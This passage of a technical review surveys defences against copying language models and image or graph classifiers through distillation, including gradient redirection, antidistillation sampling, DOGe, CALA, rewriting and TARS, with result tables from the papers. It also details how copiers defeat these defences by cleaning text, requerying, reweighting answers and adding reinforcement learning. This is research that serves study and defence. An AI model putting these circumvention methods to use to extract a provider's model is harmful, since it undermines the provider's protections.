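Other researchers have tested gradient redirection itself, though not against copiers trying to recover the original answers. The supplement to *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample*, a paper from the 2024 CVPR computer-vision conference, applies several defences to a classifier of 200 bird species. The copiers used 20,000 ImageNet photographs. Their attacks include Knockoff Nets and the paper's own SPSG, which estimates how sensitive the served model is to each patch of a photograph and trains the copy to have the same sensitivities.

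| Defence | Served model | Knockoff Nets copy | SPSG copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| Gradient redirection | 74.2% | 47.2% | 52.2% |
| MAD | 71.5% | 49.2% | 59.0% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 71.3% | 49.1% | 55.0% |

Gradient redirection did the most damage to both copies and reduced the served model's accuracy the least, which supports the ranking in the 2022 paper. But the effect was much smaller. Here the served model lost 2.9 points and the Knockoff Nets copy lost 7.0. Mazeika and colleagues reported that when the served model lost one point on the same bird data, the copy's error rose by 13.8 to 16.6 points. The reason for the difference is unclear because the supplement doesn't give the budget for gradient redirection or describe the surrogate. One possible explanation is that the surrogate hadn't trained on the copier's queries.

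Protection also varied with the attack. Across nine copying methods, gradient redirection lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 to 9.2 points, with the largest drop for SPSG.

Zhao and colleagues adapted gradient redirection to graph neural networks for their 2026 benchmark of defences and ownership marks. Unlike GRAD², their version alters only the answers to queries it flags as suspicious. The served model kept its accuracy on most of the ten graphs. On Photo, a graph of camera products, accuracy fell by about 23 points to 66.6%, which the researchers attribute to the defence flagging many honest queries. They also mention a loss of about 45 points on the Computers graph. That is hard to believe, since their own results put the defended model's accuracy at 52.4% there, higher than with any of the six comparable defences.

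The adapted defence did little to stop copying. In most cases, the copies agreed with the served model about as often as copies of an undefended model did, to within roughly five points. Agreement fell further on Photo, where results varied widely between runs, and on RomanEmpire, a graph built from a Wikipedia article.

Three of the benchmark's attacks are variants of one method that invents its own queries. On RomanEmpire, the defence affected only the variant that trains on probabilities. Its copy agreed with the defended model on 64.7% of test items, compared with 77.3% when the company returned only labels, so this copier would have done better to ignore the altered probabilities. The two variants that train on labels reached 81.0% and 77.0%, the same as with label-only answers.

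## Applying the idea to language models that return text

Someone copying a language model usually receives only text, in which each word is drawn once from the served model's probabilities. The company can therefore only change how often the model chooses each word, and can't return an altered probability, such as 0.60 where the model computed 0.70.

### What the copier learns from a drawn word

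Since the copier treats each word as a one-hot label, drawing word i makes the update at that position row i of the gradient table G. Now suppose the company draws from altered probabilities ỹ. Over many draws, word i comes up in a share ỹᵢ of them, so the average update is

Σᵢ ỹᵢ ∇log fᵢ = ỹᵀG

where fᵢ is the copy's probability for word i. This is the same blend of rows as for an image classifier. The company can therefore still steer the copy by altering the probabilities before the draw, although any single word may push the wrong way.

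The company has some advantages when its model returns text. One answer can contain hundreds of words, each of which steers the copy's training a little. A copier who sees only one drawn word can't work out the probabilities it was drawn from. The company can also alter the model's written reasoning and leave the final answer alone. But each word becomes part of the context for the words after it, so one bad choice can ruin the rest of the answer, whereas an altered answer about a photograph affects only that photograph.

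### Antidistillation sampling, step by step

The closest counterpart of gradient redirection for text comes from Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The company needs a surrogate, which they call a proxy student. This is a language model whose parameters θ the company can see, and which splits text into the same words and fragments as the served model. The method works as follows:

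1. Choose a task that the copy should do badly, such as solving mathematics problems, and collect correct solutions to it. Let ℓ(θ) be the surrogate's loss on them.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(θ) once and store it. This is the direction in which the surrogate gets worse at the task fastest.
3. Before the served model writes a word, score every candidate by how much the surrogate's loss would rise if the surrogate trained on that word.
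4. Multiply the scores by a strength λ, add them to the logarithms of the served model's probabilities, and draw the next word from the result.

Taken literally, the score in step 3 is

Δᵢ = ℓ(θ + η∇log fᵢ) − ℓ(θ)

where fᵢ is now the surrogate's probability for word i and η is the size of the training step. Computing it would take a separate training step and a full run through the task for every word in the vocabulary, and the company would have to repeat all this for every word of the answer. When η is small, however, Δᵢ/η is very close to the inner product of ∇log fᵢ and ∇ℓ(θ). The first of these is row i of G. If we call the second z, the score is the i-th entry of the value vector Gz. Antidistillation sampling thus uses the same scores as gradient redirection, with z set to the gradient of the task loss.

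For each word of the answer, Savani and colleagues approximate the scores with the two-pass shortcut described earlier, which compares the surrogate with a version of itself shifted a small distance s along z:

(Gz)ᵢ ≈ [log f(x; θ + sz)ᵢ − log f(x; θ)ᵢ] / s

They compared this finite difference with exact derivatives on an older model, GPT-2 Large, and chose s = 0.0001 for the main experiments.

This z combines two properties that Mazeika and colleagues tested separately. It is the same for every query, like the all-ones vector, so the pushes can add up, but it also has a clear connection to errors, at least in the surrogate, which the all-ones vector lacks. The company still has to hope that words that harm the surrogate also harm a copy with different parameters.

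### Where the exponential comes from

Written out, the altered probabilities are

ỹᵢ = yᵢ exp(λ(Gz)ᵢ) / Z

where y is the served model's distribution after any temperature setting, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. The greedy algorithm gives a different answer from the same scores because it works with a different measure of distance. It maximises ỹᵀGz within an ℓ1 budget. The tilt instead maximises

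ỹᵀGz − (1/λ) Σᵢ ỹᵢ log(ỹᵢ/yᵢ)

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of ỹ from y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one word to another can't help, so the rate of gain must be the same for every word:

(Gz)ᵢ − (1/λ)(log(ỹᵢ/yᵢ) + 1) = c

where c is a constant. Solving for ỹᵢ gives yᵢ exp(λ(Gz)ᵢ) times a constant, which is the tilt. A larger λ makes divergence cheaper and the push stronger.

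An ℓ1 budget would work badly for text. With ε = 0.2, the greedy algorithm gives an extra 0.10 of probability to the single highest-valued word in the vocabulary, however out of place it is, so about one word in ten could be nonsense. KL divergence depends on how likely the word was to begin with. Raising a word's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 gives a divergence of about 0.02, whereas raising a one-in-a-million word to 0.10 gives about 1.06, nearly 50 times as much. But the tilt has no hard limit, so even a one-in-a-million word can become the most likely choice if λ times its score is large enough.

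### An example with three words

Suppose the served model has just written "Three cows give 15 litres a day." Its probabilities for the next word are 0.70 for "So", 0.25 for "Now" and 0.05 for "Hmm". A toy surrogate, whose only parameters are its raw scores for these three words, gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The gradient of the surrogate's task loss is z = (−1, 0, 1), meaning that the surrogate gets worse at mathematics as "So" becomes less likely and "Hmm" more likely.

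To apply the shortcut with s = 0.01, the company lowers the raw score for "So" by 0.01 and raises the one for "Hmm" by 0.01. The surrogate's probabilities become 0.3968, 0.4008 and 0.2024. Their logarithms change by about −0.008, 0.002 and 0.012, and dividing these changes by 0.01 gives scores of −0.80, 0.20 and 1.20. These match the scores in the cat example, which used the same numbers.

| Word | Score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
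|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | −0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Now | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Hmm | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average score | | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

At λ = 0.5, the ℓ1 distance from the honest probabilities is 0.28. With that budget, the greedy algorithm would return 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19, which have a better average score of −0.17. But the KL divergence would be 0.13 instead of 0.05, because the greedy algorithm puts all the extra probability on the least likely word.

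An extra "Hmm" doesn't make a single solution less useful to the customer who reads it, but a copier's model trained on thousands of such solutions learns to write "Hmm" at the altered rate.

### How well it works

Savani and colleagues defended DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a public reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The surrogate was Qwen2.5-3B, and the copy was Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), and compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. Antidistillation sampling pushed the copy below its accuracy before any copying while the served model was still 70% accurate. Raising the temperature did so only when the served model's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

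The published examples show how the text changes as λ increases. With λ = 0.00248, the served model was right 82.0% of the time, and its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is readable apart from a stray "beverage" and the phrase "Stingy Betty". With λ = 0.00357, accuracy was 70.8%. In a solution about a painter's sales, the model first repeats the word "fiber" many times, then refuses to help with painting charges, and then solves the problem correctly. With λ = 0.00650, accuracy was 28.4%, and much of the text is gibberish in several languages.

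*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the GSM8K experiment with the same three models and reports the copy's accuracy at each setting. Its λ values are on a different scale from the original ones, so the accuracies are better for comparing the two experiments. The table shows averages over three runs. GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated the fluency of the text from 1 to 100.

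| Setting | Served model | Copy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, temperature 0.9 | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97 |
| λ = 0.0158 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96 |
| λ = 0.0237 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88 |
| λ = 0.0316 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 65 |
| λ = 0.0395 | 66.3% | 40.4% | 37 |
| No defence, temperature 1.5 | 59.8% | 56.1% | 37 |

Steering has an effect on the copy that random noise doesn't. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 severely degrades the served model but barely affects the copy. With the strongest steering setting, Llama-3.2-3B scores lower after copying than the 43.5% it scored before.

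However, at every setting that weakens the copy, the served model loses more points of accuracy than the copy does. GRAD² lowered the accuracy of image-classifier copies by 7 to 17 points for each of its six attacks when the served model lost one point. Here, the copy loses about one point when the served model loses five.

The method also did little on other tasks. On MATH, the copy scored between 13.1% and 14.0% under the same four settings, compared with 14.1% under ordinary sampling. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, the strongest setting lowered the copy's score from 51.2% to 43.6%, which was still well above the 25.6% that the copier's model scored before training.

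Running the surrogate alongside the served model adds considerable time and memory use. Dao and colleagues found that a batch of 64 answers took 89 seconds with the defence and 26 seconds without it, and that peak memory nearly doubled. The time per word rose only about 1.8 times, so their figures imply that the defended answers also contained nearly twice as many words.

Much of the extra length is probably repetition. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) examined 2,470 MATH solutions written with antidistillation sampling at a fairly strong setting. On average, 41% of each solution consisted of words or phrases repeated back to back. About 88% of the solutions reached the length limit without finishing, compared with 51% for the undefended model.

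The accuracy figures do not reflect all of this damage because Ma and colleagues obtained them with a technique called answer forcing. After the model has written its reasoning, or run out of space, they append the words "Final Answer" and an opening bracket, and the model fills in the result. A solution made up largely of the word "piston" can therefore count as correct. Such a solution might satisfy a customer who wants only the number, but it is no use to one who wants to check the working.

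### Training the defence into the served model

The company can avoid running a surrogate for every word by changing the served model beforehand. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a raw score for each word. The training aims to keep the model's solutions correct and to make its word probabilities diverge from a surrogate's, as measured by KL divergence. The second goal applies only to the reasoning, so it doesn't directly disturb the final answer.

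DOGe does not redirect gradients, because it has no target direction and does not calculate how training on a word would change the surrogate. In the example with the cows, the served model could diverge further from the surrogate by raising the probability of "So" from 0.70 to 0.90, but this would only teach the copy the right word faster. Li and colleagues give a theorem that the method harms copies, but it assumes that text far from the surrogate's predictions is hard for other models to learn from, which is most of what they need to prove.

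Their results are nevertheless strong. The same 7-billion-parameter served model gained 1.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and lost 2.4 and 0.1 points on two tests of common-sense reasoning. A Llama copy with 1 billion parameters lost 9 to 21 points across the four tests, and a similar-sized copy from Google's Gemma family lost 20 to 39. The baseline for the copies' losses is not entirely clear, because the text compares them with copies of the undefended model, while a figure caption refers to the small models before any copying.

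The method is hard to control. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on divergence from 0.00003 to 0.0001, the scores of both the served model and the copy fell to almost zero. When Dao and colleagues ran the official code, some versions of the served model dropped to about 31% accuracy on GSM8K. The usable versions scored 83 to 87%, but their copies scored 55 to 57%, hardly lower than the 57.5% for a copy of the undefended model.

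DOGe typically adds expressions of doubt and unnecessary checks to the reasoning that readers see. A language model rated between 19 and 31% of 30 solutions from each test as unnatural. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the method, the results were less favourable, with long runs of repeated phrases that began early in the text.

Dao and colleagues designed their own method, conflict-aware logit adapters (CALA), to avoid such damage. They leave the served model unchanged and train a small additional network, the adapter, which adds a correction to the raw score of each word. The company can multiply the correction by any strength δ between 0 and 1 without retraining. For each batch of the served model's solutions, the training works like this:

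1. Move a surrogate's parameters a short distance in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the solutions.
2. Adjust the adapter so that the served model's probabilities move towards those of the displaced surrogate. Only the 50 words that the surrogate considers most likely count, which keeps rare nonsense words out of the target.
3. At the same time, hold the probabilities close to the served model's original ones and to the predictions of one of its middle layers, which tend to favour fluent but less specific words.

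The two goals often require opposite changes to the adapter. If the adjustment for fluency would undo the defence, the conflict-aware part of the method adds just enough of the defensive adjustment to guarantee some progress towards the defence.

CALA borrows from gradient redirection but uses the gradient differently. Gradient redirection scores a word by how much its log-probability changes when the surrogate moves, while CALA uses the moved surrogate's probabilities directly. Because the move is short, these are probably close to the surrogate's original predictions, so the adapter may mostly make the served model write more like a smaller, weaker model. That would leave a copy less to learn, and it is the opposite of what DOGe does.

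An experiment without the move in step 1 supports this reading. The copy reached 46.2% accuracy with the served model at about 78%, compared with 47.3% under the full method with the served model at 79%. At the strongest setting, leaving out the move raised the copy's accuracy from 34.2% to 41.0%. This difference may reflect variation between runs, since three runs of the full method at this setting averaged 39.2% and varied by several points.

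Here are the averages over three runs on GSM8K:

| Strength δ | Served model | Copy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 98 |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94 |
| 0.80 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 88 |
| 0.85 | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79 |

At similar served-model accuracy, the copy usually scores about 3 or 4 points lower than under antidistillation sampling. The text improves more, with fluency at 88 instead of 65 when the served model is at about 80% accuracy. Answers then take only about a fifth longer to produce than without a defence. But the served model still loses more than 20 points before the copy falls below its starting level, so the basic trade-off hardly changes.

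Fluent reasoning can also be wrong. With the served model at about 79% accuracy, the researchers checked 50 solutions from each method by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. The reasoning was fully valid in 36 of the CALA solutions and 31 of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 42 CALA solutions with the right answer, 6 had faulty or incomplete reasoning.

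The benefit also depends on the copier. When the copy came from the Qwen family, like the surrogate, it scored 67.7% under CALA's strongest setting and 54.3% under antidistillation sampling. A copier can also discard the 20% of solutions that are least typical of the copy's original model. In one run, this raised the copy's accuracy under CALA's strongest setting from 34.2% to 44.6%, slightly above the original model's accuracy.

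### Editing the text after the model has finished

All the methods so far change the text while the served model is still reasoning in it, so the defence also harms the served model's performance. The company can instead let the model reason normally and edit the text before sending it. A copy trained on the edited text then has to reason in the edited style, which the served model never had to do.

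Ma and colleagues did this with a second language model, gpt-oss-120b, which rewrote each solution but kept the final answer. They had another model propose instructions for the rewriting, trained three small surrogate models on the text each instruction produced, and kept the instruction that lowered the surrogates' accuracy most. The instruction was to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" that would obscure the solution for non-specialists.

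The effect on the copies was far larger than with any of the methods above:

| Copy, tested on GSM8K | Trained on original text | Trained on rewritten text | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Meanwhile, the served model's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. This setup makes the method look better than it is, since the rewriting model was about 17 times larger than the one it protected, and a company that had both would probably sell access to the larger one. The results are still very good in fairer comparisons, where one model both writes and rewrites the solutions. When the 7-billion-parameter model did this, its accuracy stayed at 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B copy's accuracy fell to 30.2%. When gpt-oss-120b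 did both jobs, the copy's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9%, and the served model's accuracy almost didn't change.

The order of the two steps matters. Ma and colleagues also told the served model to write in the obscure style from the start, and the copies then did about as well as those trained on ordinary text. A model may be able to reason in any style it can write fluently, and its copy may be able to do the same. Or the small served model may have followed the instruction badly.

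This kind of rewriting involves no gradient redirection, except that surrogates help to choose the instruction. Ma and colleagues also tried a version much closer to the original idea. They adjusted the numbers that represent each word to raise a surrogate's loss on test problems after one training step, then replaced each result with the nearest real word. Another version, which needs less computation, raises the surrogate's loss on the solution itself. Both harmed the copies much less than rewriting by instruction did. The researchers don't explain why, but these methods can only replace each word with a nearby one, while a rewriting model can restructure the whole solution.

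Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes sentences from the model's reasoning. It looks for thought anchors, the sentences that later reasoning depends on most, using attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Certain parts of the model repeatedly draw on the same few sentences. TARS deletes up to k sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks. Within each group, it starts with the sentences that receive the most attention. It keeps the statement of the problem and the final answer, so the served model's accuracy can't change.

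TARS harms a copy by leaving out steps the copy would need to learn. In a test on one copy, deleting random sentences did much less damage, which suggests that the choice of sentences matters. TARS uses neither a surrogate nor gradients with respect to a copy's parameters.

The researchers mainly wanted to make the defence hard to notice, since a copier who recognises altered text can discard it or ask again. TARS avoids the repetition that makes antidistillation sampling noticeable, but deleting sentences leaves gaps that raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. On MATH, deleting ten sentences raised perplexity by 46%, while antidistillation sampling raised it by at most 7%. The paper also proves an upper limit on detectability, which is proportional to both k and the amount of earlier text the model uses. For a model that uses thousands of words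 of earlier text, this limit is far too loose to guarantee that the deletions would go unnoticed.

In a direct test, a copier asked for four solutions to each MATH problem and kept the longest correct one. This raised the accuracy of the copy, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, from 7.9% to 11.0% under antidistillation sampling, but left it at 11.9% under TARS with ten deletions. TARS had provided less protection to begin with, however, and it didn't lower the copy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

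### What is left for the reader

Readers of TARS output lose the sentences that express doubt or reverse an earlier conclusion, which are often the most useful for deciding whether to trust the answer. The loss is worst in short solutions. On GSM8K, a language model rated the undefended text 4.89 out of 5 overall, the text with five deletions 4.68, and the text with fifteen deletions 1.73.

Rewriting also makes the text less useful to readers, which is harder to measure. A language model that judged MATH solutions gave the rewritten text 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the original, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. But a language model can easily follow dense technical prose. A schoolchild who wants help with a sum probably can't, and the instruction that produced the text asked for exactly that effect. None of these studies asked human customers how useful they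 found the altered text.

A company could also hide all of its model's reasoning, and the largest providers come close by showing only a summary. Hiding the reasoning is the baseline for judging altered reasoning, just as returning only the label was for altered probabilities. On GSM8K, copies trained on answers alone did slightly worse than copies trained on rewritten solutions. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile only if the rewritten reasoning, which is harder to follow, is still more useful to customers than a summary or the answer alone.

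## Whether the damage survives further training

Researchers usually test a defence for language models by training a copy once on the altered text and measuring its accuracy straight afterwards. That score can be a poor guide to how well a rival firm's final model will perform, because the firm can clean the text before training, ask again when an answer is bad, and then train the copy further by other methods. Earlier tests on image classifiers showed that a defence can lose much of its protection when the copier adapts.

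Some defences fail even against a copier who does none of this. Jiang's *DistillGuard* (2026) tests nine versions of defences that alter or withhold a model's output, on three sets of problems. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the copy scored between 93 and 103% of what a copy of the undefended model scored. The exception was removing the written reasoning, which cut the copy's score on competition mathematics to 46%. The served model and the copy came from the same Qwen family, which may have helped the copier.

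### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, the copy learns from its own attempts instead of the served model's text. The usual method for mathematics is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The copy writes several solutions to a problem whose answer the copier knows.
2. A program gives each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and rescales the results.
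4. The copier adjusts the parameters to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so before rescaling each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the copy learns nothing from that problem.

When the copier trains on the served model's text, the company influences every update, because that text determines which log-probabilities rise. In reinforcement learning, the copy generates its own text, and the checking program sets how much weight each sample gets in the update. The company has then influenced only the copy's starting parameters.

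A bad start to reinforcement learning matters most when the copy almost never solves a problem. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 94% of the time, compared with 8% of the time if the chance is 1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore repair a copy that has become unreliable much more easily than it can teach one to solve problems it always fails.

A capable copier has good reason to combine copying with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained five small models with copying alone, reinforcement learning alone, and copying followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone always beat copying alone, and the combination always beat both. Copying first added only 0.5 to 1.3 points for three Qwen models, but more than 6 points for a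 Llama and a Gemma model. According to the researchers, copying makes the model try a wider range of solutions, including some it would otherwise almost never write, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful ones more common.

### The defence before and after

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which steers each choice of word so that the text harms a copy trained on it. The served model was a Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained with reinforcement learning, and the copy was the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. They tested three strengths, which reduced the served model's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86% of its original value. The table shows the copy's average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

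| Text the copy trained on | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Served model cut by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Served model cut by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Served model cut by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The damage disappeared at the two lower strengths. The defended copies finished slightly ahead, probably by chance. In a nearly identical experiment without a defence, the same researchers measured 35.8% before and 41.6% after, so runs can easily differ by a point or two.

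Only the highest defense strength did lasting harm to the copy, and at that strength the served model was of little use to customers. Even then, the copy recovered almost completely on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, reaching 45.3% compared with 45.6% for the undefended copy. The lasting loss was on the two harder sets, where the copy scored about 8% before the further training. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning works poorly when the model rarely succeeds.

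However, the first row of the table weakens the case against the defence. A model that had never seen the served model's text reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, only 0.3 points below the undefended copy, so the defence had almost no gain from copying to prevent. The results on Minerva Math, one of the harder sets, are better evidence against the defence. The undefended copy reached 39.4% there, compared with 36.9% without copying, and the copies at the two lower strengths kept nearly all of that gain.

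The researchers also ran the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B as the copy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen as the served model. Copying helped this copier more, and the defence held up better:

| Text the copy trained on | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Served model cut by 10% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Served model cut by 30% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

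Here the damage grew during reinforcement learning. At the 10% setting, the defended copy was 1.4 points behind the undefended one before reinforcement learning and 5.6 points behind afterwards. Both defended copies also finished below the model that had not copied, so this copier would have done better not to train on the text.

Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the Llama copies may simply have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any company would accept a 10% loss of accuracy, and weaker settings had no clear effect on the Llama copy even before reinforcement learning. Neither table includes margins of error, but "easily break" describes the Qwen result much better than the Llama one.

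### When a bad start does lasting harm

There is independent evidence that reinforcement learning can undo bad training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on 361 versions of the GSM8K solutions. They inserted six kinds of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into 10% to 100% of the solutions. The model's average score fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases. Across all the versions, the score before reinforcement learning barely predicted the score after it.

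Their explanation is that the written solutions mainly teach the model how to lay out an answer, while reinforcement learning teaches it to reason. In one test, they first trained the model on just eight three-line sums, all wrong. After reinforcement learning, it reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when it had first trained on thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% when it had seen no examples. If the benefit comes from layout, a defence that keeps its text readable for customers probably leaves the copier most of that benefit.

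These results come from one small model and one set of easy problems, and the program that inserted the errors didn't select them for lasting harm. Larger experiments show a closer link between early and final scores. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one series with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Early scores therefore help predict final ones, but not well enough to establish whether a defence works.

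Kang and colleagues also found that some training data raised a model's early score but made its score after reinforcement learning lower than if it had skipped that data. Training only on short solutions, or repeating the same solutions too often, tended to produce good early scores but disappointing final ones. A defence might exploit this by aiming for text that limits how much the copy can improve with further training, whatever its initial accuracy.

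### Three facts about the copier

Reinforcement learning is only one of the things a test can leave out. Libon and colleagues propose describing every copier by three facts:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests the copier can send.
- The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the copier has.
- The interface profile covers what customers may send besides the prompt, what the provider does to the answer before delivering it, and what comes back with the text.

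A copier with 5,231 problems who asks each one twice has D = 5,231 distinct prompts and Q = 10,462 total requests. The two budgets are separate because finding a new, useful prompt takes effort, while repeating an old one costs only the price of a request. Work on the copier's own computers counts toward neither budget, since the provider can't limit it.

Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling, using the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems as Savani and colleagues, who introduced the method. They concentrated on five strengths at which the served model was still at least 70% accurate. In the original test, the copier sent each problem once and trained on the responses. At the higher strengths, this training left the copy less accurate than it had been before.

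Simple changes to these assumptions reversed the result. Basic cleaning of the collected text, with no extra requests, raised the copy above its starting accuracy at all five strengths. Doubling the number of queries, and using some of them on problems the served model had got wrong, almost removed the effect of the three weakest settings. Also giving the copier one more input option, which some providers offer and others have withdrawn, added about five points. With that option and even more queries, the copy recovered almost fully at all five strengths.

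Extra requests stopped helping at much higher strengths, because the served model rarely produced a usable answer however often the copier asked. Honest customers would also have struggled to get usable answers.

That observation suggests how large a query budget a test should allow. Libon and colleagues define the matched-utility budget as the number of problems, D, times the average number of requests an honest customer would need to get a correct answer. Suppose the defended model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.5. The customer needs 1.11 attempts for each problem in the first half and 2 for each in the second, or 1.56 overall. A copier with 5,231 problems therefore gets about 8,100 requests. A stronger defence gives the copier a larger budget. In the experiments, this budget was enough for nearly complete recovery at the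 higher strengths among the five tested.

The comparison slightly favors the copier. In these tests, the copier could identify wrong answers because GSM8K comes with correct ones, while an honest customer often can't tell that an answer is wrong and so doesn't ask again. A copier collecting essays or legal advice would find it much harder to decide which answers to replace.

### A game between the company and the copier

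Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat copying as a game in which the company moves first. It replaces its honest distribution over answers, y, with an altered one, ỹ. The copier then gives some of the collected answers more weight than others, which produces a third distribution, w. Each answer i has a value vᵢ, which measures how much training on it would help the copy. The company wants to solve

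minimise over ỹ the maximum over w of Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Both players face limits. The KL divergence of ỹ from y can't exceed the company's budget, which protects customers, and the KL divergence of w from ỹ can't exceed the copier's, because the copier can only choose among answers it has received. If each player responds to a fixed choice by the other, the best responses are both exponential tilts:

ỹᵢ ∝ yᵢ exp(−λvᵢ) and wᵢ ∝ ỹᵢ exp(ηvᵢ)

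The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ and η set the strength of each tilt. Antidistillation sampling approximates the company's formula when v is the rate at which training on an answer would lower the copy's task loss.

Substituting the company's formula into the copier's gives wᵢ ∝ yᵢ exp((η − λ)vᵢ). If both players use the same values vᵢ and η equals λ, the tilts cancel and the copier recovers the honest distribution. In the earlier three-word example, the defence at λ = 1 changed probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A copier who weighted these words by the opposite tilt would recover the original probabilities. A real copier sees only a sample of the answers and computes the values on a different model from the company's surrogate, so the cancellation is only partial.

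The damage was still large after further training in the experiments. The table gives averages over three runs on GSM8K, with a Llama-3.2-3B copy. "Passive" means the copier gave every answer the same weight.

| Defence | Served model | Passive copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
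| Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |

Reweighting the answers let the copier regain about three quarters of the accuracy lost to antidistillation sampling. The proportion was similar on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the copy's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 13.5%, compared with 15.2% for an undefended copy.

Allouah and colleagues derived another defence from the same game, called product of experts, which needs less computation. They treat an answer as valuable when the served model assigns it a much higher probability than a surrogate does. The best response is then to raise the served model's probabilities to the power 1 − γ and the surrogate's to the power γ, multiply them, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the served model gives three words probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the surrogate gives them 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and γ is 0.5, the result is 0.56,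 0.33 and 0.11. The company needs no gradients, and the text is easier to check than under antidistillation sampling. The two defences were about equally strong against the adaptive copier.

The copier in this study did not clean the text or ask again, so the researchers regard their adaptive figures as a lower limit on what a copier could achieve. None of the three studies combines these measures with reinforcement learning.

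### What defenders can reply

A defence that a determined copier can overcome may still be worth having if it makes copying more expensive. Asking twice doubles both the copier's bill and the traffic that the provider can inspect. Reinforcement learning adds less to the cost, because a copier who wants the best possible model would pay for it anyway. It is also cheap for small models. Misra and colleagues estimate that each of their runs took less than three hours on one graphics processor.

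In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) offer their defence as a low-cost deterrent. They alter answers only for users whom the provider has flagged as copiers, and these users keep paying for text that looks genuine. To prepare, they have the served model answer the same prompts normally and in an unhelpful style, such as dense jargon or reasoning that first goes down a dead end. They then average the difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions. Adding a scaled version of this average to the model's activity as it writes pushes its text towards the chosen style, and the provider can switch styles from one request to the next.

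Honest customers lose nothing under this scheme if the provider flags the right people, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume it does. A change of style seems like damage that reinforcement learning could repair, if the copy still learns a usable layout.

Many copiers are less capable than a large laboratory, so a defence that stops only these weaker copiers still has some value. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs answers that a program can check. Mathematics and programming have such answers, but much writing and advice does not, so damage to a model's ability to write or advise may last longer. All the reinforcement learning experiments described here used mathematics.

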